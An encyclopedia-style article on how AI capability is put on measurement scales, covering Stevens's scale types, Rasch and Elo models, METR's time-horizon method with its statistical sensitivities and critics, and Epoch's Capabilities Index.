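# Measurement scales for AI capability and difficulty, and the forecasts built on them

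## Kinds of scale and what a forecast needs from them

Forecasts of progress in artificial intelligence (AI) usually take the form of a line on a graph. The horizontal axis shows each model's release date or the amount of computing used to train it, and the vertical axis shows a number for how capable the model is. The forecaster extends the line to see what models may be able to do in a year or in five. No instrument measures capability directly, so researchers build the capability scale from the time people need for the tasks that models are given, combined scores on many tests, ratings of how demanding each task is, or the errors a model makes in predicting text. How they build the scale determines which statements about the line are meaningful.

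Four hypothetical models, released six months apart, can handle tasks that take a skilled person 1, 2, 4 and 8 hours respectively. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, calls such a figure a time horizon. It is the length of task, in skilled-human time, at which METR expects the model to succeed at a stated rate, usually 50%. On a graph in hours, the gains are 1, 2 and 4, so the curve bends upward and progress appears to be accelerating. On a graph of the base-2 logarithm of hours, the same models sit at 0, 1, 2 and 3, so the line is straight and progress appears steady. Both graphs show the same data. The two descriptions conflict only if they are about an ability underlying the hours, and which is right then depends on whether the step from 4 to 8 hours is a bigger gain in ability than the step from 1 to 2.

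### Order, intervals and a zero

The usual vocabulary for this problem comes from a dispute about measuring loudness. A committee of the British Association for the Advancement of Science spent seven years debating whether human sensation can be measured, and its members disagreed about as much at the end as at the start. Stevens (1946), in *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement*, replied that there are several kinds of measurement, which differ in how far the numbers can be changed and still serve their purpose. Length, for example, can be measured in inches or centimetres, which are equally legitimate, as *Statistics and Theory of Measurement* (1996) puts it. A permissible transformation converts one legitimate set of numbers into another, and the fewer such transformations a scale allows, the more information its numbers carry.

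| Scale | Permissible transformations | Examples | A claim about AI models that needs it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinal | any monotone transformation, meaning one that keeps the order but may stretch or shrink the gaps | hardness of minerals, places on a leaderboard | "A is better than B" |
| Interval | x′ = ax + b, with a above zero | Celsius, calendar dates | "progress was faster this year than last" |
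| Ratio | x′ = ax, with a above zero | Kelvin, length, hours of work | "A is twice as capable as B" |

(Stevens also has a nominal scale, for numbers that serve only as names, like those on football shirts. It plays no part in forecasting.)

Temperature shows why the distinctions matter. If water warms from 10 to 20 and then to 40 degrees Celsius, its Fahrenheit readings are 50, 68 and 104. The second rise is twice the first on both scales (20 against 10, and 36 against 18), so that comparison is a fact about the water. The Celsius reading also doubles each time, but that depends on the scale's arbitrary zero, and the Fahrenheit readings grow by factors of 1.36 and then 1.53. On the Kelvin scale, which starts from absolute zero, water at 40 degrees Celsius is about 7% hotter than water at 20.

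Saying that one model is "better" than another requires only an ordinal scale, which ranks scores. *AI benchmarking has a Y-axis problem* gives an example from FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems. A model that solves half of them is probably better at mathematics than one that solves a third. "Faster progress" compares one gain with another, so it requires an interval scale, on which equal differences in score represent equal differences in capability. "Twice as capable" requires a ratio scale, which also has a true zero. So does "growing exponentially", because exponential growth means multiplying by the same factor in each period. Stevens therefore reserves logarithms for ratio scales. If a scale's zero is a convention, adding a constant to every score doesn't change what the scores mean, but it does change the shape of the curve when their logarithms are plotted.

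Hours pass this test because zero hours is a real zero. But hours are a ratio scale of time, not ability, so a model with an 8-hour horizon does not necessarily have twice the ability of one with a 4-hour horizon. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, an essay of August 2026, describes two steps, from the reading to whatever the test measures, and from there to what people care about. The order of readings tends to be preserved through both steps, but the sizes of the differences between them are preserved only if both steps are close to lawlike, which they seldom are. For example, getting 6 questions out of 10 right rather than 4 does not make someone 50% better at mathematics. Stevens was also cautious about human intelligence, which he thought psychologists could assess on ordinal scales intended to approximate interval ones.

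### The logistic formulas

The most systematic attempts at an interval scale for AI borrow their statistics from human testing. An item response model infers ability and difficulty together from who answered what correctly. Truong and Koyejo (2025), in *AI Measurement Science*, begin with the one-parameter version, also called the Rasch model:

$$P(\text{correct}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\theta - \beta)}}$$

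Here θ is the test-taker's latent ability, β is the question's difficulty, and the expected score depends only on the gap between them. The link function is the assumed curve that converts this gap into an expected score, in this case the logistic curve. When ability equals difficulty, the test-taker has a 50% chance of answering correctly. The chance is 73% when ability is one unit above difficulty and 88% when it is two units above.

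The two-parameter version adds a slope *a* for each question, which psychometricians call its discrimination:

$$P(\text{correct}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-a(\theta - \beta)}}$$

The slope measures how sharply the success rate changes as ability rises past the question's difficulty. With a slope of 2, the same two test-takers would succeed 88% and 98% of the time, and with a slope of 0.5, they would succeed 62% and 73% of the time.

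In the Rasch model, one more unit of ability multiplies the odds of success (the chance of success divided by the chance of failure) by *e*, about 2.7, on every question, however hard. The difficulty cancels out of any comparison between two test-takers, a property that Georg Rasch called specific objectivity. When slopes vary, the same unit multiplies the odds by 1.6 on a question with slope 0.5 and by 7.4 on one with slope 2, so a unit of ability no longer has a fixed effect on the odds. Epoch AI, a research organisation, uses the version with slopes for its Capabilities Index, with whole benchmarks in place of questions.

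Are the abilities at least on an interval scale? Perrier (2025), in *Towards Measurement Theory for Artificial Intelligence*, lists a capability score from an item response model as his example of one, though he calls the score hypothetical. Within the formula he is right. Add 5 to every ability and every difficulty, and no prediction changes. Double them all and halve the slopes, and again nothing changes. That is just the freedom that x′ = ax + b describes. The trouble is that the formula itself is optional. Write A for *e* to the power θ and B for *e* to the power β, and the Rasch model becomes

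$$P(\text{correct}) = \frac{A}{A + B}$$

which gives identical predictions for every test-taker on every question. Abilities of 0, 1, 2 and 3 have become 1, 2.7, 7.4 and 20. No pile of exam papers, however high, could favour one numbering over the other. The steps in θ are equal because the modeller wrote down a link function that works on differences, and the "no good y-axis" essay presses the same objection against the index: drop the assumption that every benchmark's curve has the same shape, give or take a shift and a stretch, and the data fix ability only up to a monotone transformation.

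We can apply the formula to the four imaginary models by taking ability as the natural logarithm of the time horizon, difficulty as the natural logarithm of the task's length, and the slope as 1. The odds of success then equal the horizon divided by the task's length, and the last column shows each model's chance of success on a one-hour task.

| | Hours | Log₂ of hours | Chance on a one-hour task |
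|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 1 | 0 | 50% |
| Model 2 | 2 | 1 | 67% |
| Model 3 | 4 | 2 | 80% |
| Model 4 | 8 | 3 | 89% |
| Model 5, on a straight line through the last two | 12 | 4 (16 hours) | 98% (44 hours) |

Measured by that chance, progress is slowing down. The bottom row is more worrying for a forecaster, because extending a straight line through the two latest points gives a fifth model a horizon of 12, 16 or 44 hours, depending on the axis. Choosing an axis and then drawing a straight line therefore amounts to choosing a curve. A percentage can't sensibly be extended this way for long, since the step after next would give 107%.

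A forecast of when a threshold will be crossed needs only a scale that preserves order and a curve that continues to hold. Equal steps on the scale don't have to represent equal steps in ability. For example, hours and log hours give the same date for the horizon passing 16 hours, as long as the curve is converted along with the axis.

### Elo, and chess as a test case

Games look like the best hope for a real measurement scale, because what people count in a game is very nearly what they care about. The Bradley-Terry model gives each player a strength, and a player of strength A beats one of strength B with probability A / (A + B), which is the formula above with an opponent in place of the question. Strength is on a ratio scale, and doubling it doubles a player's odds of winning against every opponent.

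The Elo rating familiar from chess is the logarithm of this strength, with a convenient unit:

$$\text{Elo} = 400 \log_{10}(\text{strength}) + \text{constant}$$

A lead of 100 points multiplies the odds by 10 to the power ¼, about 1.78, so a player with that lead should take about 64% of the points. A lead of 400 multiplies the odds by 10, which gives about 91%. These are odds on points rather than wins, because a draw counts as half a win. Since the constant is arbitrary, a rating of 2,800 is not twice a rating of 1,400 in any useful sense, but a gap of 100 means the same odds anywhere on the list. One unit of ability in the Rasch model corresponds to about 174 Elo points.

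Papers report that chess programs, unlike AI in some other fields, have improved only linearly. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, notes that this is roughly true of their Elo ratings, but that their odds of beating a player of fixed strength have grown exponentially. If a program gains 50 Elo points a year, those odds double about every two and a half years and grow tenfold in eight, while its percentage score against that player levels off as it approaches 100%. Ord finds it unclear whether "linear" or "exponential" is the better description. A new test by Hernández-Orallo (2026), in *Artificiality's First Exam*, has a similar ambiguity. It expresses difficulty and ability in bits, on what he calls a ratio scale. Each further bit stands for a doubling of the effort needed to search for the answer, so steady gains in bits are exponential gains in search.

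Some claims hold for both a measure and its logarithm. Ord points out that if a measure goes to infinity by some date, its logarithm does so by the same date. But if a measure grows faster than exponentially, its logarithm may not. Ord also compares METR's time horizon to an engineer's mean time between failures. An infinite horizon would mean perfect reliability on tasks of the kind in the test, at any length, but a machine could reach that and still lack other abilities, such as learning on the job.

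The odds of winning are reliable in chess, but doubling them does not quite mean "twice as good at chess". The best programs now never lose to people, which would make their advantage infinite, though much of it comes from never blundering. Outside games, the odds of winning are an even worse measure of how good a model is. A model that outscores another in 999 out of 1,000 coding contests has odds of about 1,000 to 1, but few programmers would call it a thousand times better at coding.

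### When the forecast misses

One family of forecasts puts computing power or data along the bottom in place of dates. A scaling law is a fitted formula that predicts a model's loss or score from its size, its data or its training compute. A common form is

$$L(C) = E + \frac{A}{C^{\alpha}}$$

where L is the training loss (the average error in predicting the next piece of text), C is the compute, and E, A and α are numbers that researchers estimate from models they have already trained. With α at 0.05, to pick a value for illustration, ten times the compute removes about 11% of the loss above the floor E. Loss has a true zero, like reaction time in people. And as with reaction time, halving it says little about whether the owner is twice as clever, so a scaling law can be exactly right about loss and leave open what the model will be able to do.

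Suppose a forecaster expects the fifth imaginary model to reach 16 hours, and the testers report 12. The data may be wrong. For example, the automatic graders may have rejected some correct solutions, and the figure rises to 16 once the testers fix the graders. The measure may also be wrong. The test might contain hardly any tasks longer than 8 hours, or the people who timed the tasks might have been slower than skilled workers would be, and correcting either problem would change the rule that converts results into hours. Or the 12-hour figure may be right and the forecaster's curve wrong, because the horizon did not double this time.

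People who amend a forecast often confuse revising the measure with revising the forecasting model. One can tell them apart by checking whether the score of a model tested long ago changes. Revising the measure changes it, as repairing the data can, while revising the forecasting model changes only the numbers for models that nobody has tested yet. A change of units is different from both. OpenAI's GPT-5 first scored 2.7 on Epoch's index and later 150, which the "no good y-axis" essay attributes to a change in how Epoch set the scale. If every other model's score changed by the same formula, ax + b, the change neither added nor removed information.

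The check also catches a change of curve presented as a better measure. A forecaster whose straight line in hours missed may switch to a straight line in log hours and describe this as an improved measure. The readings are the same with their logs taken, and only the curve has changed, from linear to exponential. The new curve needs the same defence as any other: a reason to expect it, and a test on models that were not used to choose it.

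## Difficulty measured by how long a task takes people

METR's time horizon comes from an item response model. METR sets each task's difficulty in advance, as the logarithm of the time the task takes a skilled person, whereas such models usually infer difficulty from the results. It uses the results only to infer how well each AI model performs on tasks of a given difficulty. Setting difficulty this way lets METR express the time horizon in hours, but it also causes most of the doubts about the measure.

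### From the stopwatch to the curve

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) introduced the measure with 170 tasks. Time Horizon 1.1, the version METR used for most of 2026, has about 230 tasks in about 80 families (groups of similar tasks, such as crosswords of different sizes). Of these, 66 are single steps that take a person seconds, such as identifying which of four files is a shell script. Another 157 come from the HCAST collection and take a person from a minute to 30 hours. For example, looking up a fact on Wikipedia takes a minute, converting a data file to another format takes 56 minutes, and speeding up a trading simulator with custom code for graphics chips takes 8 hours. The last five are machine learning research problems from the RE-Bench set.

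For HCAST, METR hires software engineers, machine-learning engineers and security specialists, who have about five years' experience on average. They get the same instructions and computing environment as the AI models, and METR records their screens and times them. The task's length is the geometric mean of the times of successful attempts, so times of 1 hour and 4 hours give 2 hours rather than 2.5. If nobody tried a task, or nobody succeeded, a researcher estimates its length. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) puts the share of tasks without a valid human time at 29%.

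RE-Bench instead gives everyone eight hours, and the average score that people reach in about that time becomes the pass mark. For tasks that take seconds, METR's own employees answer in a purpose-built web app, because the usual set-up adds several seconds to every timing.

Each AI model then attempts every task six to eight times, and METR marks each attempt as a pass or a fail. (What to do about passes that a model gets by cheating is a separate problem.) Tasks from large families count for less: in a family of nine, each task has a third of the normal weight. METR then fits a logistic curve to the results:

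$$P(\text{success}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\beta(\ln h - \ln t)}}$$

Here *t* is the task's length, *h* is the model's 50% time horizon and β is the slope. METR fits *h* and β separately for each AI model, choosing the values that make the observed passes and fails most probable. The two-parameter model used for exams instead gives each question its own slope.

The odds of success are (*h*/*t*) to the power β. Setting the odds to p/(1 − p) and solving for *t* gives the horizon at any success rate p:

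$$t_p = h\left(\frac{1}{p} - 1\right)^{1/\beta}$$

A model with a 50% horizon of 12 hours and a slope of 0.6 has an 80% horizon of about 71 minutes. An 80% success rate means odds of 4 to 1, so the task has to be shorter than the 50% horizon by a factor of 4 to the power 1/0.6, or about 10.1. These horizons and this slope are very close to those of Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026. With a slope of 1, the same 50% horizon would give an 80% horizon of 3 hours.

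The 80% horizon comes from the same two-parameter curve as the 50% horizon, so it adds little independent evidence. One of the original paper's main authors, writing for METR in January 2026, called it something of an afterthought and pointed out that it can drop when a model improves only on tasks it usually fails. The curve also doesn't explain how models fail. *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026), which applies METR's method to a set of mathematical programming puzzles, describes the logistic curve as a convenient form and gets much the same ranking of models from an exponential one.

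### Is a longer task a harder one?

Over the whole range of tasks tested, the time a task takes people is a good predictor of how often AI models succeed at it. Kwa and colleagues at METR found that the logarithm of human time accounts for 83% of the variation in tasks' average success rates. But that range runs from seconds to many hours, and any sensible measure of difficulty would separate picking out a file from writing code for a graphics chip. When one reader reran the analysis without the tasks under a minute, the logarithm of human time accounted for about 50% of the variation, with almost the same slope.

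Human time is a much weaker guide to difficulty among tasks of similar length. GPT-5 has a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that, on tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, it always succeeds on about a third, always fails on another third, and has mixed results on the rest. A "50% chance on a two-hour task" therefore mostly reflects uncertainty about which two-hour task the model will get. Nguyen and Fithian found the same pattern in all 26 AI models they studied. When a model attempts the same task repeatedly, its attempts all succeed or all fail 83% of the time, whereas the curve of success against task length would predict about 60% if the attempts were independent.

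A Bayesian reanalysis from February 2026 estimated how much a task's difficulty for AI models varies around the value predicted by the time it takes people. One standard deviation of this variation is equivalent to multiplying the task's length by 4.7, so a ten-minute task that is one standard deviation harder than average for its length is as hard for an AI model as an average 47-minute task. At two standard deviations, the factor is about 22.

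Some of this spread comes from errors in the human times. In a March 2026 research note, METR compared successful attempts by different people at the same task, and compared researchers' estimates with times that people recorded later. About 80% of single attempts fell within a factor of 3 of the task's true length, and about 80% of estimates fell within a factor of 4. By a rough calculation (the two analyses use different models), errors of that size would explain a little under half of the unexplained variance for tasks with estimated lengths, and at most a quarter for tasks that someone was timed completing. The rest presumably reflects real differences between people and AI models, since some tasks are slow for people but easy for AI models, and others are quick for people but hard for AI models.

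Nguyen and Fithian also dropped the assumption that difficulty rises in a straight line with log time, and fitted a curve that could take any rising shape. The result is close to a straight line except between about 2 and 30 minutes, where it is nearly flat, so a half-hour task is hardly harder for AI models than a two-minute one. Their curve also predicted results better than the straight line did on task families left out of the fit, mostly because of gains for models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes. An observation in the appendix to the original paper may explain the flat stretch. When METR's staff watched recordings of people doing tasks of 5 to 15 minutes, they saw that people often spent a quarter to three-quarters of the time reading the instructions or working out how to submit an answer. If that is why one task takes longer than another, there is no reason to expect the longer one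 to be harder for an AI model.

### Two meanings of an 80% horizon

Tasks that take people the same amount of time vary in difficulty, so "80% success on one-hour tasks" is ambiguous. In the February reanalysis, a task length is a model's "typical" horizon if the model has an 80% chance of success on a task of average difficulty for that length, and its "marginal" horizon if the model has an 80% chance of success on a randomly drawn task of that length.

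Suppose a model has an 80% chance (odds of 4 to 1) of completing a one-hour task of average difficulty. Suppose also that half of one-hour tasks are easier, with odds of 20 to 1 (95%), and half are harder, with odds of 0.8 to 1 (44%). The model then succeeds on a random one-hour task about 70% of the time. One hour is its typical 80% horizon, which assumes average difficulty, but its marginal 80% horizon, which averages over easier and harder tasks, is shorter. The two horizons are equal at 50%, because the same fivefold spread in odds gives success rates of 83% and 17%, which average 50%.

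The reanalysis found that typical horizons were roughly ten or more times longer than marginal ones. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from early 2025, it estimated a typical 80% horizon of 21 minutes and a marginal one of 0.8 minutes, compared with METR's published figure of 15 minutes. Its author argued that the marginal figure is the one that matters to someone about to hand over a task, and that METR's figure was closer to a typical horizon.

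METR staff disputed the second claim. METR fits its curve to all the tasks of a given length, both easy and hard, so variation in difficulty already flattens the slope and shortens the 80% horizon. METR also never estimates the average difficulty of tasks of a given length, which it would need to compute a typical horizon. The author conceded the point. A statistician who works with METR agreed that the marginal horizon is the right target, but his own Bayesian model gave 80% horizons for recent models that were about twice METR's figures. He suspected that the reanalysis produced such low horizons because it treated researchers' guesses at task length as measured times, which made bad guesses look like large variation in difficulty. The claim that METR's 80% horizons are ten times too long therefore looks too strong, though an error of a factor of two in either direction would not be surprising.

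### How far the number depends on the analysis

METR's March note reworked the results for Claude Opus 4.6, which then had the longest horizon of any model it had measured.

| Analysis | 50% horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|
| Standard | 11 h 59 min |
| Failures on tasks under 15 minutes replaced with successes | about 9 h |
| One slope shared by all AI models | about 8 h 20 min |
| Standard, adjusted for noise in task lengths | 7 h 38 min |
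| Private tasks only | 7 h 11 min |
| Private tasks only, adjusted for noise | 5 h 20 min |

METR's standard figure already includes a correction made on 3 March 2026. Before then, its fitting procedure penalised steep slopes. Statisticians use such penalties, a technique called regularisation, to stop a model from fitting noise, but METR had no good reason to pull slopes towards zero, and the penalty made every curve slightly too shallow. Removing it cut recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20%. The change was plainly justified, and it was a revision of the measure because it altered the scores of models that METR had already tested.

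In the second row of the table, the model's horizon shrinks even though its results improve. This can happen because the logistic curve has only two adjustable numbers, the horizon and the slope, which are fitted together. A steep curve predicts very few failures on very short tasks. With a 9-hour horizon and a slope of 0.95, it gives a one-minute task about a 1 in 400 chance of failure. Real models fail trivial tasks more often than that, and METR's fitting method penalizes confident errors heavily. The curve can allow for more failures on short tasks only by becoming flatter. With a 12-hour horizon and a slope of 0.6, the predicted failure rate at one minute is about 1 in 50.

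But the flatter curve still has to match the results on tasks of a few hours, so it is lower for short tasks and higher for long ones, and it crosses 50% at a longer task length. The suite has no tasks longer than 30 hours, so there is little data to constrain the curve for long tasks. When METR replaced the short failures with successes, the curve steepened. The 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, while the 80% horizon almost doubled, to over 2 hours. (From these figures, the two curves cross between 5 and 6 hours.) Opus 4.6 was the only model whose 50% horizon fell substantially, probably because its horizon was the closest to the length of the suite's longest tasks.

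METR tried about ten other ways of fitting the curve, including some that capped success at 99.5%, some with fatter tails, and some that imposed no particular shape. For Opus 4.6, the reasonable ones differed by a factor of about 1.5 in the 50% horizon and 2 in the 80% horizon. METR compared them by leaving out one family of tasks at a time and predicting each model's results on the omitted family. The logistic curve with a single slope shared by all AI models predicted best, which suggests that estimating a slope for each model adds more noise than information. Nguyen and Fithian got the same result on all but one of their 12 accuracy scores.

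The choice of tasks matters more. METR has published about 15% of the suite, so a model could have seen those tasks in training. Leaving them out usually changes a 50% horizon by 5 to 10%, but it shortens Opus 4.6's by 40%, or nearly five hours. Most of that drop comes from four RE-Bench problems, on which Opus 4.6 passed 86 to 100% of its attempts and its predecessor, Opus 4.5, passed between none and half. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of the public tasks, and METR thinks the model is simply good at optimisation problems.

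Noise in the task lengths also pushes the top of the scale upwards. Many of the tasks that METR rates as longest are rated that way partly because someone overestimated their length, as happens with the extreme values in any noisy data. To estimate the effect, METR added more noise to the lengths, recorded how much the horizons grew, and extrapolated back to zero noise, which gave the figure of 7 hours 38 minutes. METR warns against relying on this figure and cannot rule out a correct reduction of anywhere from nothing to 60%.

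These variations generally stay inside METR's published confidence intervals, mainly because the intervals are so wide. For Opus 4.5, the estimate was 4 hours 49 minutes, with an interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. Much of the error is common to all models, since a suite whose tasks are unusually easy for their length makes every model's estimate too high. METR therefore trusts the trend across models more than any single model's estimate, and says it makes little sense to care whether one model is 10% ahead of another.

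### Whose hours, and at what work

The hours in a 12-hour horizon measure how long tasks take people, not how long an AI model can work unattended. AI models are typically several times faster on the tasks they complete. METR counts a thousand one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, not as a thousand-hour task, because a thousand people could share them out. A model with a 12-hour horizon may still be too unreliable for shorter tasks, since some work is worth automating only at success rates of 98% or more. METR says it would need about 300 very varied tasks in each range of lengths to measure a 99% horizon.

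The task times also reflect how long newcomers take. METR compares the people it timed to new hires or freelance contractors, who don't know the project they are working on. In a small experiment, Kwa and colleagues gave contractors some real repair jobs from METR's own software. The contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintain it. One fix took a maintainer 5 minutes and a contractor 81 minutes. AI models succeeded about as often as the contractors' times would predict, and less often than the maintainers' times would predict. If that ratio also held for long tasks, a 12-hour horizon would correspond to between 40 minutes and about two and a half hours of a maintainer's time. This range is only suggestive, because the experiment covered just a few small jobs.

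If one applies the same formula to the contractors' passes and fails, they have a time horizon of about 1.5 hours, even though METR paid them for up to 8 hours per task. Kwa and colleagues think this figure is artificially low, since many people gave up early to move on to better-paying tasks or lacked the right expertise. A claim that an AI model has "passed the human time horizon" would depend largely on how METR paid its contractors.

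Almost all of METR's tasks involve software, machine learning or cybersecurity. In July 2025, METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* applied the method to nine existing benchmarks. Competition mathematics, science questions and programming gave horizons of roughly 50 to 200 minutes for the best models of the time. Operating a computer by looking at the screen and clicking gave horizons 40 to 100 times shorter, though they were growing at a similar rate. These figures are rougher than those for METR's own suite. Several of the benchmarks publish only an overall percentage, which isn't enough to estimate both a horizon and a slope, so METR used the average slope from its own tasks.

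In some domains, task length is a poor predictor of whether a model will succeed. METR excluded a benchmark if, for most models, doubling the task's length multiplied the odds of failure by less than 1.28. Questions about videos failed this test when METR used the video's length as the task's length. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro answered 82% of questions correctly on clips under two minutes and 67% on videos of half an hour to an hour. If that decline continued, its horizon would be a video of more than 1,000 minutes, which is a poor measure of its ability because a question may concern only one moment of a long video. More surprisingly, the price of a freelance programming job, which should reflect the hours of work involved, had no significant relation to whether OpenAI's o1 could do it. METR has not found an explanation.

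### The case against the baselines

Witkin, the harshest critic, argues in *Against the METR graph* that nothing in the graph is worth saving. He objects that the tasks are artificial because a program marks them, no other people are involved, and single mistakes rarely matter. METR had already listed these differences from real work and scored its tasks for "messiness". On the messier half, no model up to early 2025 succeeded more than 30% of the time. Kwa and colleagues reply that success rates rose at a similar pace on the messier and tidier halves, which supports the graph's trend but not the absolute task lengths it shows. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues from data released by OpenAI and Google that the research tasks AI models complete inside those companies are much shorter than the models' benchmark horizons suggest.

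Witkin mainly criticizes how METR chose and paid the people it timed. METR recruited them largely through its employees' professional networks, and the original paper had about three successful attempts per task. It paid them by the hour, so working slowly earned more. It also offered bonuses for success and for the fastest time, but only one person per task could win the speed bonus. Witkin concludes that the human times, and so the horizons, are too long. METR agrees on its own page that the times are probably longer than an expert would need, because the workers lacked context. Other choices shorten the times. METR counts only successful attempts, which leaves out people who struggled for hours and failed, and it uses the geometric mean, when the arithmetic mean would add about 25%. Nobody has measured the net effect, which would require timing a new group of workers who are paid differently.

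An error that doubles every task's estimated length also doubles every horizon, but it does not change the doubling time. Witkin answers that longer tasks are probably overestimated by a larger factor, since expertise saves more time on a long project than on a short chore. If the 1-hour tasks really take half an hour and the 16-hour tasks really take 2 hours, a model that went from the first to the second would have made two doublings instead of four. METR replies in its January note that the task lengths span a factor of about 10,000, so even an error of this kind would not change the long-run doubling time much. METR concedes that the recent part of the trend is more sensitive to such errors, because most of the long tasks have no timed human attempts. The statistician who works with METR estimates that about 5 of the 30 longest tasks have them.

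Witkin also points out that METR's confidence intervals treat the human times as exact, and METR acknowledges this in its March note. In the original paper, METR tested the effect of random errors in the times and found that they barely changed its forecast, but systematic errors could change it more. METR and Witkin also measure leaked answers differently. METR counts 28 of the 157 HCAST tasks as public, while Witkin, using the risk ratings in METR's own description of HCAST, found that 21 of 35 task families carried some risk that models had seen the tasks or their solutions. Dropping the tasks that METR counts as public doesn't show whether models had seen any of the others.

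The shortage of long tasks became pressing during 2026. In May, when METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, it marked measurements above 16 hours as unreliable. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) followed in November as METR's next update. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update adds tasks with far longer estimated human times and open-ended tasks that require judgment, on which the models did worse. METR's staff found none of the evaluations designed by AI models useful. Longer tasks extend the scale, but Nguyen and Fithian warn that difficulty may not keep rising with log time as it has so far. It could level off again beyond 30 hours, and a model would then cross that range quickly without having improved much.

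## One capability score from many benchmarks

METR has to time people before it can place a task on its scale. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) needs no human times, because Epoch infers how hard each benchmark is from the scores of the AI models that took it. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) describe the method in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*. They wanted a measure that outlasts individual benchmarks, which are informative only while models score in the middle. FrontierMath can't show whether GPT-2 is better than OpenAI's first GPT model, because both would score 0%. WinoGrande, a common-sense reading test from 2019, can't show whether OpenAI's later model o3 is better than o1, because both would get nearly everything right.

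The method uses the two-parameter logistic formula, treating each benchmark as a single exam question. A model's expected score on a benchmark depends on the model's capability minus the benchmark's difficulty, multiplied by the benchmark's slope.

### Linking tests through a shared model

Suppose that three models have taken two benchmarks between them, and that only model B has taken both.

| | Easy benchmark | Hard benchmark |
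|---|---|---|
| Model A | 50% | not tested |
| Model B | 88% | 27% |
| Model C | not tested | 73% |

If we assume for now that both slopes are 1, the natural logarithm of a score's odds equals the model's capability minus the benchmark's difficulty. We set the easy benchmark's difficulty at 0. Model A has even odds on it, so its capability is 0. Model B has odds of about 7.4 to 1, so its capability is 2. B scores 27% on the hard benchmark, which puts B one unit below that benchmark's difficulty, so the difficulty is 3. C scores 73%, which puts it one unit above the difficulty, at 4. Models A and C never took the same test, but B's scores on both benchmarks place them 4 units apart. The formula also predicts the missing scores, about 5% for A on the hard benchmark and 98% for C on the easy one.

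The slopes are harder to estimate. The four scores in the table would fit just as well if the hard benchmark had a slope of 2 and a difficulty of 2.5, and model C had a capability of 3. Testing model A on the hard benchmark could in principle distinguish the two slopes, since A should score 5% if the slope is 1 and less than 1% if it is 2, but noise could easily hide so small a difference. Ho and colleagues therefore leave out models with results on three or fewer benchmarks. They still suspect that their difficulty estimates for the newest benchmarks are too high, because few models do well on them and most of the scores lie on the flat part of the curve.

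Scores near 100% also give imprecise estimates of capability. *A benchmark is a sensor*, a blog post that fits a simplified version of the index, estimates that a score of 50% on FrontierMath's hardest problems would place a model at 161.6 ± 0.75 on Epoch's scale, while a score of 95% would place it at 176 ± 4. The curve of score against capability is about a fifth as steep at 95% as at 50%, so the same noise in the score produces about five times as much uncertainty in the capability estimate.

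### Fixing the zero and the unit

As with any item response model of this kind, the benchmark scores alone do not determine the scale's zero or unit, which statisticians call a lack of identifiability, so researchers have to choose both. Ho and colleagues give WinoGrande a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1, which puts GPT-4 at 1.60 and GPT-5 at 2.65. The estimates changed very little when they anchored the scale to other benchmarks instead.

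The public index instead anchors its scale by fixing Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. If the Claude 3.5 Sonnet anchor is the June 2024 version, which scores 1.81 in the paper, one of the paper's units equals about 24 index points. If new results suggested that the two anchor models were closer together than Epoch had thought, they would still be 20 points apart, and the other gaps on the scale would grow.

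Epoch fits all the models and benchmarks jointly, so refitting with new results can slightly change an old model's score even if nobody has retested that model.

Slopes in the public index are per index point. Epoch AI's *Methodology* compares WeirdML, in which models write machine-learning code, with ARC-AGI, a set of abstract puzzles. Both benchmarks have a difficulty of 145.4.

| Expected score | WeirdML (slope 0.08) | ARC-AGI (slope 0.21) |
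|---|---|---|
| Capability of 140 | 39% | 25% |
| Capability of 145 | 49% | 48% |
| Capability of 150 | 59% | 72% |
| Points needed to go from 20% to 80% | about 35 | about 13 |

Raising a score from 20% to 80% changes the odds from 1:4 to 4:1, which adds 2.77 to their natural logarithm. Dividing 2.77 by each slope gives the bottom row. Ho and colleagues interpret the slope as reflecting how widely a benchmark's tasks vary in difficulty. If the tasks are about equally hard, a model that can do one needs little more capability to do most of them, so the score rises quickly. Because slopes differ, the same gain in capability can raise a score by 47 percentage points on ARC-AGI and by 20 on WeirdML.

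### Least squares and the Bayesian version

The 2025 paper fitted the formula to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. Those scores cover about a fifth of the possible model-benchmark pairs. The fit uses them to estimate 253 numbers, which leaves about five scores per number. In November 2026, Epoch AI's Alexander Barry and Emilia Álvarez announced that the public index would use a Bayesian model, which estimates a range of plausible values for each number instead of a single best one. They said this gives better-justified uncertainty estimates and allows direct comparisons between models.

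| | 2025 paper | Current index |
|---|---|---|
| Method | least squares, with a penalty on large values | Bayesian model, with a prior for each number |
| Noise in scores | the same at every score | largest at 50%, smaller towards 0% and 100% |
| Models included | at least 4 scores | at least 4 scores between 10% and 90% |
| Uncertainty | how far one value can move before the fit gets 5% worse | 90% credible interval |
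| Anchor | WinoGrande | Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5 |

The least-squares and Bayesian versions use the same logistic curve. The Bayesian priors for capability and difficulty are flat over a wide range, while the prior for slopes pulls them towards a common value. The two versions also treat noise differently, which matters most for the best models. Least squares counts a miss of 5 percentage points equally whether the expected score is 50% or 95%. In the Bayesian version, a benchmark with a typical error of 10 points at an expected score of 50% has a typical error of about 4 points at 95%. A score of 95% therefore leaves about 2.3 times as much uncertainty about capability as a score of 50%, compared with five times under least squares.

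The two anchor models have no uncertainty on this scale because their scores are fixed. Every other model's interval shows the uncertainty in its position relative to them.

### How well one number predicts scores

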